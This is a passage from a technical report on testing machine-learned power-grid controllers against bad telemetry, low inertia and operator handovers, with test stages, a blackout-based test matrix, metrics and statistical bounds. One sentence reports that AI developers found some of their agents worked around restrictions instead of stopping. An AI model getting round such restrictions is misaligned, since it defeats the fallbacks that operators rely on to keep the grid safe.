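In the main test, the safety layer rejected 0.78% of the proposals, or about 70 in 8,800 steps. The learned controller reduced the accumulated area control error by more than 99%, but the conventional controller's error was only 0.26 megawatt-seconds, or about 0.07 kilowatt-hours. The simulation balanced supply and demand at every step, so frequency hardly depended on the controller, and its lowest value was 59.407 hertz with both. Shamseldein acknowledges that the 99% figure could mislead on its own.

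The rejection rate also varied greatly. The next table uses the inertia constant, the number of seconds that a generator's stored energy could supply its full rated power.

| Inertia constant of the grid | Proposals rejected |
|---|---|
| 5.2 seconds (the original model) | 99.9% |
| 4.1 seconds | 99.9% |
| 3.1 seconds (the main test) | 1.6% |
| 2.1 seconds | 11.5% |

The controller was almost useless on the grids with more inertia, which are normally easier to control. Shamseldein attributes this to training on the 3.1-second grid. But this explanation is incomplete, because the training data also varied inertia between 3 and 8 seconds, which should have covered the two cases with the worst results. When Shamseldein retrained the controller on the full data, the safety layer rejected 14% of its proposals. The 0.78% figure therefore describes one trained version on one grid rather than the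 design in general.

The fallback kept frequency within limits throughout the inertia tests, which supports having one. The evidence on line failures is weaker, because the power-flow software found a solution for only one of the 20 failures Shamseldein tried.

None of these tests included bad data. Shamseldein lists delayed telemetry, corrupted telemetry and missing readings as immediate future work. The omission is serious for this design, because the safety layer starts from the same readings as the controller:

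predicted flow = measured flow + effect of the proposed change

Suppose a line can carry 1,000 megawatts and its reading has frozen at 700, while the true flow has risen to 950. If the controller proposes a change that adds 100 megawatts, the safety layer predicts a flow of 800 and approves the change, but the true flow rises to 1,050, which exceeds the line's limit. The rejection rate would stay low, so the system could appear healthy.

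Switching to the conventional controller would not necessarily help either, because it can also act on frozen readings, as TenneT's did in 2019.

### How other studies have handled bad data

Dehghani and colleagues tested voltage control with lost inverter capacity, but not with false readings. Experiments with real inverters, such as Sandia's, can reveal communication problems, but testing a controller's fallback requires causing those problems deliberately.

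Frost and Nieße injected false data into a simulated neighbourhood from step 20 and activated the program that excludes faulty agents at step 36. They measured how long the remaining agents took to agree, how good their solution was and how many messages they sent. They also trained a neural network on the agents' messages to detect the false values. It worked no better with data from a group of similar agents, such as all the wind turbines, than with data from a single agent. Their test is a useful model because it separates normal operation, the fault and the response, although a neighbourhood's energy plan changes far more slowly than the frequency of a small grid.

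These studies are too few to show how often researchers test controllers without bad data. The 2021 contest and Shamseldein's tests assumed complete, accurate readings, while Frost and Nieße did not. A utility may also have tested its controller with bad data even if a paper on that controller reports no such test, since utilities rarely publish their acceptance tests.

The language-model agents described earlier do not control equipment, but one could still harm the grid if it guessed at missing data and an operator acted on the result. In October 2026, AI developers reported that some of their agents had worked around restrictions instead of stopping. This matters for grids because a fallback is a restriction that the agent must obey when its data fails.

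### Storms, low inertia and real operators

A simulator can miss the hardest conditions even when its individual calculations are right. In the 2021 contest, Grid2Op calculated power flows in five-minute steps, and an ordinary flow calculation doesn't model inertia or changes in frequency. The final seven seconds before South Australia's blackout would take up less than one-fortieth of a step. The contest can therefore test how an agent handles overloaded lines, but it provides no evidence about how one would handle a fast collapse.

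The opponent's faults were also milder than those of a real storm. It removed heavily loaded lines more often, which is realistic, but it never removed two lines at once. In South Australia, three transmission lines failed permanently within 41 seconds. If line failures were independent and occurred about once a day, the chance of two more in the 41 seconds after the first would be about one in nine million, so drawing more random faults would almost never produce such a cluster. The opponent also never cut a communication link, as a storm can.

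What counts as low inertia also depends on the grid. The British tests used a value that was low for Britain but still high enough to limit the initial fall in frequency to about 0.3 hertz per second, a twentieth of the rate in South Australia. Shamseldein's lowest-inertia test was more extreme for its grid, but it forced supply and demand to balance, which removed most of the effect that low inertia would have had.

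These experiments largely left out people. The 2021 contest represented the operator as a number that fell with each warning, and a scenario ended when the grid failed, so nobody took over from an agent. The organisers set the ideal warning time at 35 minutes because they assumed a person needs that long to study a problem and decide what to do.

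## How to test a controller's behaviour when its measurements fail

To learn how its own controller will behave, a utility needs to test it with bad data, a fast-changing grid and a human operator all at once. It can do so in five stages, starting with cheap tests that cannot harm anyone and ending with limited control over the real grid.

Simulated tests need both the true state of the grid and the readings that the controller receives. Engineers corrupt only the readings, because they need the true values to measure how long the controller was wrong. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, used software that alters a controller's input while the simulated grid continues to run on the true values.

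### Five stages of testing

| Stage | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded events | Whether the controller detects a known data fault, and how fast | Whether its actions would have helped |
| Simulation with injected faults | How the controller and the grid affect each other, over thousands of runs | Anything missing from the model of the grid |
| Real hardware joined to a simulated grid | Whether the actual devices and links fall back as designed | How the real grid would respond |
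| Running alongside operators without authority | How often real telemetry causes false alarms | What the controller's commands would have done |
| Limited live use | Whether small actions have the predicted effect | How the controller handles a rare emergency |

Engineers could replay TenneT's 44 hours of frozen readings to a new controller and time how long it takes to reject them. But the recorded frequency would not respond if the controller changed a power plant's output. Recordings also have gaps. Digital Substation reports that Spain had too few phasor measurement units for investigators to fully reconstruct the oscillations before the 2025 blackout. Ferrandon-Cervantes and Alvarez-Bustos instead reproduced the cascade in a simulation of a standard 39-node test grid. Such a simulation can respond to a controller, but passing a test on 39 nodes is weak evidence of how the controller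 would behave on a grid the size of Spain's.

Engineers can combine faults in simulation. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids* (2026) tests a learned controller with noisy readings, unmonitored nodes and wrong figures for the grid's electrical properties. Combining these faults is useful because a controller may rely on its model of the grid to identify bad readings, and that model may also be wrong. Shared benchmarks make results easier to compare. *RL2Grid* (Donti, 2025) presents a benchmark, designed with grid operators, that gives every controller the same tasks and safety limits. Utilities could add a common set of data faults to it.

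The third stage tests the real devices. British tests of this kind revealed a fallback that did not start. Engineers should unplug cables, stop clocks and switch off the main power supply. They should also test the return to normal, since that step set off Chile's blackout in 2025.

In the fourth stage, the controller receives live telemetry but its commands go only to a log. HSI's *AI in the Control Room*, a company blog post, recommends this kind of read-only or advisory use before an AI model gets any control. Control rooms rarely lose their data, so rather than wait for real faults, engineers can freeze a reading in the controller's copy of the data while the operators still receive the correct value. If the controller's commands then differ from the operators', someone has to work out which decision was right, because only the operators' decision took effect on the grid.

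Live use should begin with actions that are easy to undo, such as switching one reactor, while separate relays protect the equipment. EPRI suggests a related test, in which a grid operator makes small changes to power plants' output and watches how the grid and its controls respond.

Regulation can delay live trials. According to NERC's *New Technology Enablement and Field Testing* (2024), a utility can run a field test under NERC's process only after NERC has accepted a proposal to write or change a standard. The utility must therefore identify the gap in the rules before the test that might reveal it. The paper proposes a programme for earlier trials, RETINA, which was only a concept in December 2024. It would include trials of AI and of decisions based on PMU data.

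### Checking the simulator and the training room

A simulator's results depend on how accurately it models the grid, and engineers can check that model against a real blackout. On 15 August 2023, a 500,000-volt line in Brazil disconnected when it should not have, although it was operating within its limits, and customers using more than 23,000 megawatts lost power. In *Dynamic Analysis of the August 15th, 2023 Partial Blackout* (2026), Pestana, Torres and colleagues at Brazil's grid operator found that the operator's models had overestimated how much reactive power wind and solar plants could supply. They corrected the models using PMU and fault-recorder data, and the simulation then reproduced the event more accurately.

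After Sri Lanka's 2025 blackout, the grid's owner went door to door to collect logs from thousands of inverters, according to EPRI. The logs improved the models used in real time and helped explain why the inverters had tripped. A corrected model should predict a second disturbance that engineers did not use to correct it. If it doesn't, they may have fitted it to one event without fixing the underlying error.

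Tests of handovers need operators as well as software. EPRI reports that some European grid operators train staff only on the job, while others may use simulators that cannot reproduce the fast behaviour of modern grids. Such a simulator can test how an operator handles an overload that develops over 20 minutes, but not a voltage collapse that takes 80 seconds. The nuclear industry has international standards for the accuracy of its training simulators, and EPRI suggests similar standards for grid simulators.

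Nuclear power and aviation, which EPRI uses as comparisons for training, also use safety cases. A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. For a grid controller, one claim might be that it never disconnects customers because of a single bad sensor. The safety case would list the tests that support this claim and the conditions they did not cover, so engineers know when a new inverter or software update makes the evidence out of date.

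### A test matrix based on the three blackouts

This matrix is original to this report, and its pass marks are illustrative. Its tests vary the fault, the grid's inertia and whether an operator is available.

| Fault | Inertia | Desired behaviour with an operator | Desired behaviour without one | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms silent while data is good (Ohio, 2003) | High | Read breaker positions directly; hand over with a list of open lines and the next likely overload | Act within preset limits; disconnect customers only on two independent signs of danger | Reports the dead alarm program within 2 minutes and lists every open line |
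| | Low | The same, with fast frequency control still running | The same, with fast frequency control still running | As above, and responds to a lost generator as fast as when alarms work |
| Unmodelled setting trips generators (South Australia, 2016) | High | Report that plants are not following their models; recommend lower imports | Lower imports within preset limits | Within 5 minutes, the grid could survive a second loss of the same size |
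| | Low | Discharge batteries at once; disconnect customers if the interconnector nears loss of synchronism; tell the operator afterwards | The same, with a record for the next operator | Batteries respond within 1 second; interconnector stays connected; no more than 600 MW of customers cut off |
| Voltage rises among unmeasured solar plants (Spain, 2025) | High | Connect reactors automatically; ask the operator to arrange more voltage control | Connect reactors; stop any action that raises voltage | First reactor connects within 10 seconds of passing 420 kV; peak stays below 430 kV |
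| | Low | The same, with fast reserves ready to replace plants that trip | The same, with fast reserves ready | As above, and frequency stays above 49 Hz |

Only the Ohio case was mainly a failure of monitoring, so the other two rows need no fault in the telemetry itself.

The two-minute mark assumes that the controller sends a test event through the alarm program every minute and reports a fault after two failures. The 600-megawatt limit comes from AEMO's simulation of a scheme that kept South Australia connected. If voltage climbs by half a kilovolt a second, it reaches 425 kilovolts after ten seconds, leaving the reactors some time to work before it reaches 430.

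Inertia matters least in the Spanish case, because the main problem there is reactive power, but the simulator has to include voltages on local wires. World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* notes that high voltage can affect small solar units even when transmission voltage is acceptable. A controller could therefore keep transmission voltage within its limit while losing solar plants that it cannot monitor.

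Engineers should also change the hidden details between runs. If the wind turbines always stop after their third voltage dip, designers may tune the controller to expect that. The limit could instead vary from two dips to ten, and some runs could have no limit. Each run with a fault needs a matching run without one, because otherwise a controller that always goes into fallback would look cautious and reliable.

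### What to measure

Six measures cover most of what can go wrong:

- Customers lost: the electricity that customers do not receive, in megawatt-hours. Disconnecting 200 megawatts for half an hour counts as 100.
- Time outside limits: how long voltage, frequency or the flow on a line stays beyond its allowed range.
- Harmful actions taken: actions that leave the grid worse off than if the controller had not taken them. Engineers can find these by rerunning the simulation without each action.
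- Needless handovers: cases that the controller passes to an operator although deciding itself would have had a lower expected loss.
- Missed handovers: cases that the controller keeps although the operator would have had the lower expected loss, even after the delay.
- Time spent wrong without knowing it: how long the controller's picture of the grid is outside an agreed tolerance while its own checks report no problem. TenneT's controller would have scored many hours on this in 2019.

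Testing a controller requires more than one measure of performance. Tjhay and colleagues tested an existing learned controller on a 14-node grid over 35 runs, each up to four weeks long in five-minute steps. At each step, a random fault could set a reading to zero or change its size. Faults lasted half an hour on average. When the chance of a new fault was 20% per step, the controller kept the grid running for about 95% as long as it did with good data, but it needed considerably more actions to do so. Counting only blackouts would not have revealed the extra switching, which wears out equipment and can confuse operators.

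Improving one measure can also make another worse. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 test runs contain a fault that requires the controller to hand over to an operator. With a sensitive data check, the controller misses two of these handovers and makes 95 needless ones. With a less sensitive check, it misses 15 and makes five needless ones. The sensitive check prevents 13 missed handovers but adds 90 needless ones, so it is better only if a missed handover does more than about seven times as much harm as a needless one.

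This comparison depends on how common faults are. If only one real case in 1,000 needs an operator, the sensitive check would make about 360 extra needless handovers for each missed handover it prevents. Test sets usually contain far more faults than normal operation, so engineers should recalculate the results for realistic fault rates before choosing a setting. Dai and colleagues recommend weighing missed detections against false alarms, delays and reviewers' workload.

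Other measures conflict too. A controller that does nothing takes no harmful actions, but it may let a blackout spread. One that switches reactors very quickly may reduce the time that voltage is outside its limits but make an oscillation worse. Each measure should have its own pass mark, because a single combined score could hide a serious weakness.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose that a controller fails in a fraction p of runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that n of them all succeed is

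(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For large n, that gives

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 runs without a failure, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

| Independent runs | Upper bound with no failures | Upper bound with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 63 |
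| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 630 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 6,300 |

If engineers fix the controller after a failure, they have a new version and should start counting again. They also have to consider how often the controller will lose its measurements in service. If 100 sites each lose their measurements ten times a year, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean about one failure a year across all the sites.

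This bound holds only if the runs are independent. Shamseldein's main test of a learned controller had 8,800 steps, but these came from 22 runs of 40 seconds each. If none of the runs had failed, treating every step as independent would give an upper bound of 0.03%. But steps within a run share the same conditions, so the 22 runs would support an upper bound of about 13%.

Repeated scenarios cause a similar problem. If engineers create 3,000 runs by making 100 small variations of each of 30 recorded days, the results for each day will probably be alike. A standard correction divides the number of runs by

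1 + (runs per day − 1) × correlation

With a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 runs provide only about as much information as 59 independent runs, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to about 5%.

Faults that occur together are an even bigger problem. Suppose a line outage and a failed communications link are each present 1% of the time. If a simulator treats them as independent, both appear in one run in 10,000, and 3,000 runs have a 74% chance of never including the combination. But if storms cause both, the link might be down during half of all line outages, and the combination would occur one time in 200, or 50 times as often as in the simulator. Passing all 3,000 runs would then give almost no evidence about how the controller handles a condition it will face regularly.

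More runs do not correct an unrealistic simulator. The upper bound on the failure rate applies only to the simulated grid. If behaviour that the simulator leaves out also causes failures in 1% of cases on the real grid, even a million clean runs cannot reduce that 1%. In Brazil, for example, repeating simulations with the old models would just have overestimated reactive power again.

### Searching for damaging combinations

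Tests based on past blackouts may prepare a controller poorly for the next one. A controller that passed replays of the Ohio and South Australia blackouts might still have failed in Spain, where the problem was high voltage.

Replays are still worthwhile because known weaknesses can return. In the western United States, for example, a firmware update restored old inverter settings. But tests should also search for new combinations of factors. Several factors combined to cause the Iberian blackout, and testing each one separately could have missed the danger.

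Testing every combination of failures is impossible on a large grid. With 1,000 components and one second per simulation, testing every pair would take about six days, every group of three more than five years, and every group of five about 260,000 years. *Risk of Cascading Blackouts Given Correlated Component Outages* (2019) explains that exhaustive searches of large grids are impractical beyond pairs.

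*Estimating Cascading Failure Risk with Random Chemistry* (2014) describes a much faster method. It starts with a random set of 80 outages that causes a large blackout in simulation. It then tries random subsets of 40 until one also causes a large blackout, and repeats this with 20, 14, 10, 7 and 5 outages. If 20 attempts at any size fail, it starts again with a new set. Finally, it tests every pair of the remaining five outages, then every group of three, and so on, until it finds a smallest set that still causes a blackout. After finding the first set of 80, a successful search needs at most about 150 simulations.

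Engineers could adapt this method by adding data faults to the list of outages. A set of faults might include a tripped line, a frozen voltage reading and an operator who does not answer. Designers would then learn from the smallest damaging set which faults they need to keep from occurring together.

Tjhay and colleagues provide good evidence that searching for weaknesses finds some that random tests miss. They trained a second program to choose when and how to alter the controller's readings. Its changes cut the controller's total reward, survival time and reward per action to less than 30% of normal. The program changed about 53 of every 1,000 decisions, compared with 34 when random faults began at every step, so the choice and timing of the faults probably mattered more than their number.

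But a weak search can make a controller look safer than it is. Another of their programs changed readings by up to 10% at every step to make the controller's preferred action look worse, but the controller kept more than 90% of its reward and survival time. The more damaging program could also replace readings with zero or a very large number, and a simple range check would probably have caught some of those changes. The test grid was small too, so the results are better evidence that searching is useful than of how vulnerable a controller would be on a full-sized grid.

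The search should cover conditions that could plausibly occur. Dai and colleagues propose defining a range of credible changes from normal conditions, finding the worst case within it, and reporting normal and worst-case results together. If the range is too narrow, the test will miss real dangers, but if it is too wide, designers may make the controller so cautious that it is of little use.

A search also cannot find anything its simulator cannot represent. Searching AEMO's models before the 2016 blackout could not have revealed the wind turbines' ride-through limit. But AEMO could still have tested the effect by simulating randomly chosen plants disconnecting after a voltage dip. EPRI similarly suggests that control rooms could add artificial oscillations to their simulations to see how the grid responds. Such tests partly address the limitation, because engineers can prepare for generators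 tripping unexpectedly without knowing the cause.

Engineers should keep results from a search separate from the count of clean random runs. Because a search deliberately looks for failures, the share of its runs that fail does not estimate how often the controller will fail in service. Engineers should also withhold some of the damaging combinations from the controller's designers and use them only for the final test. Otherwise the controller may pass only because it was fitted to those combinations.
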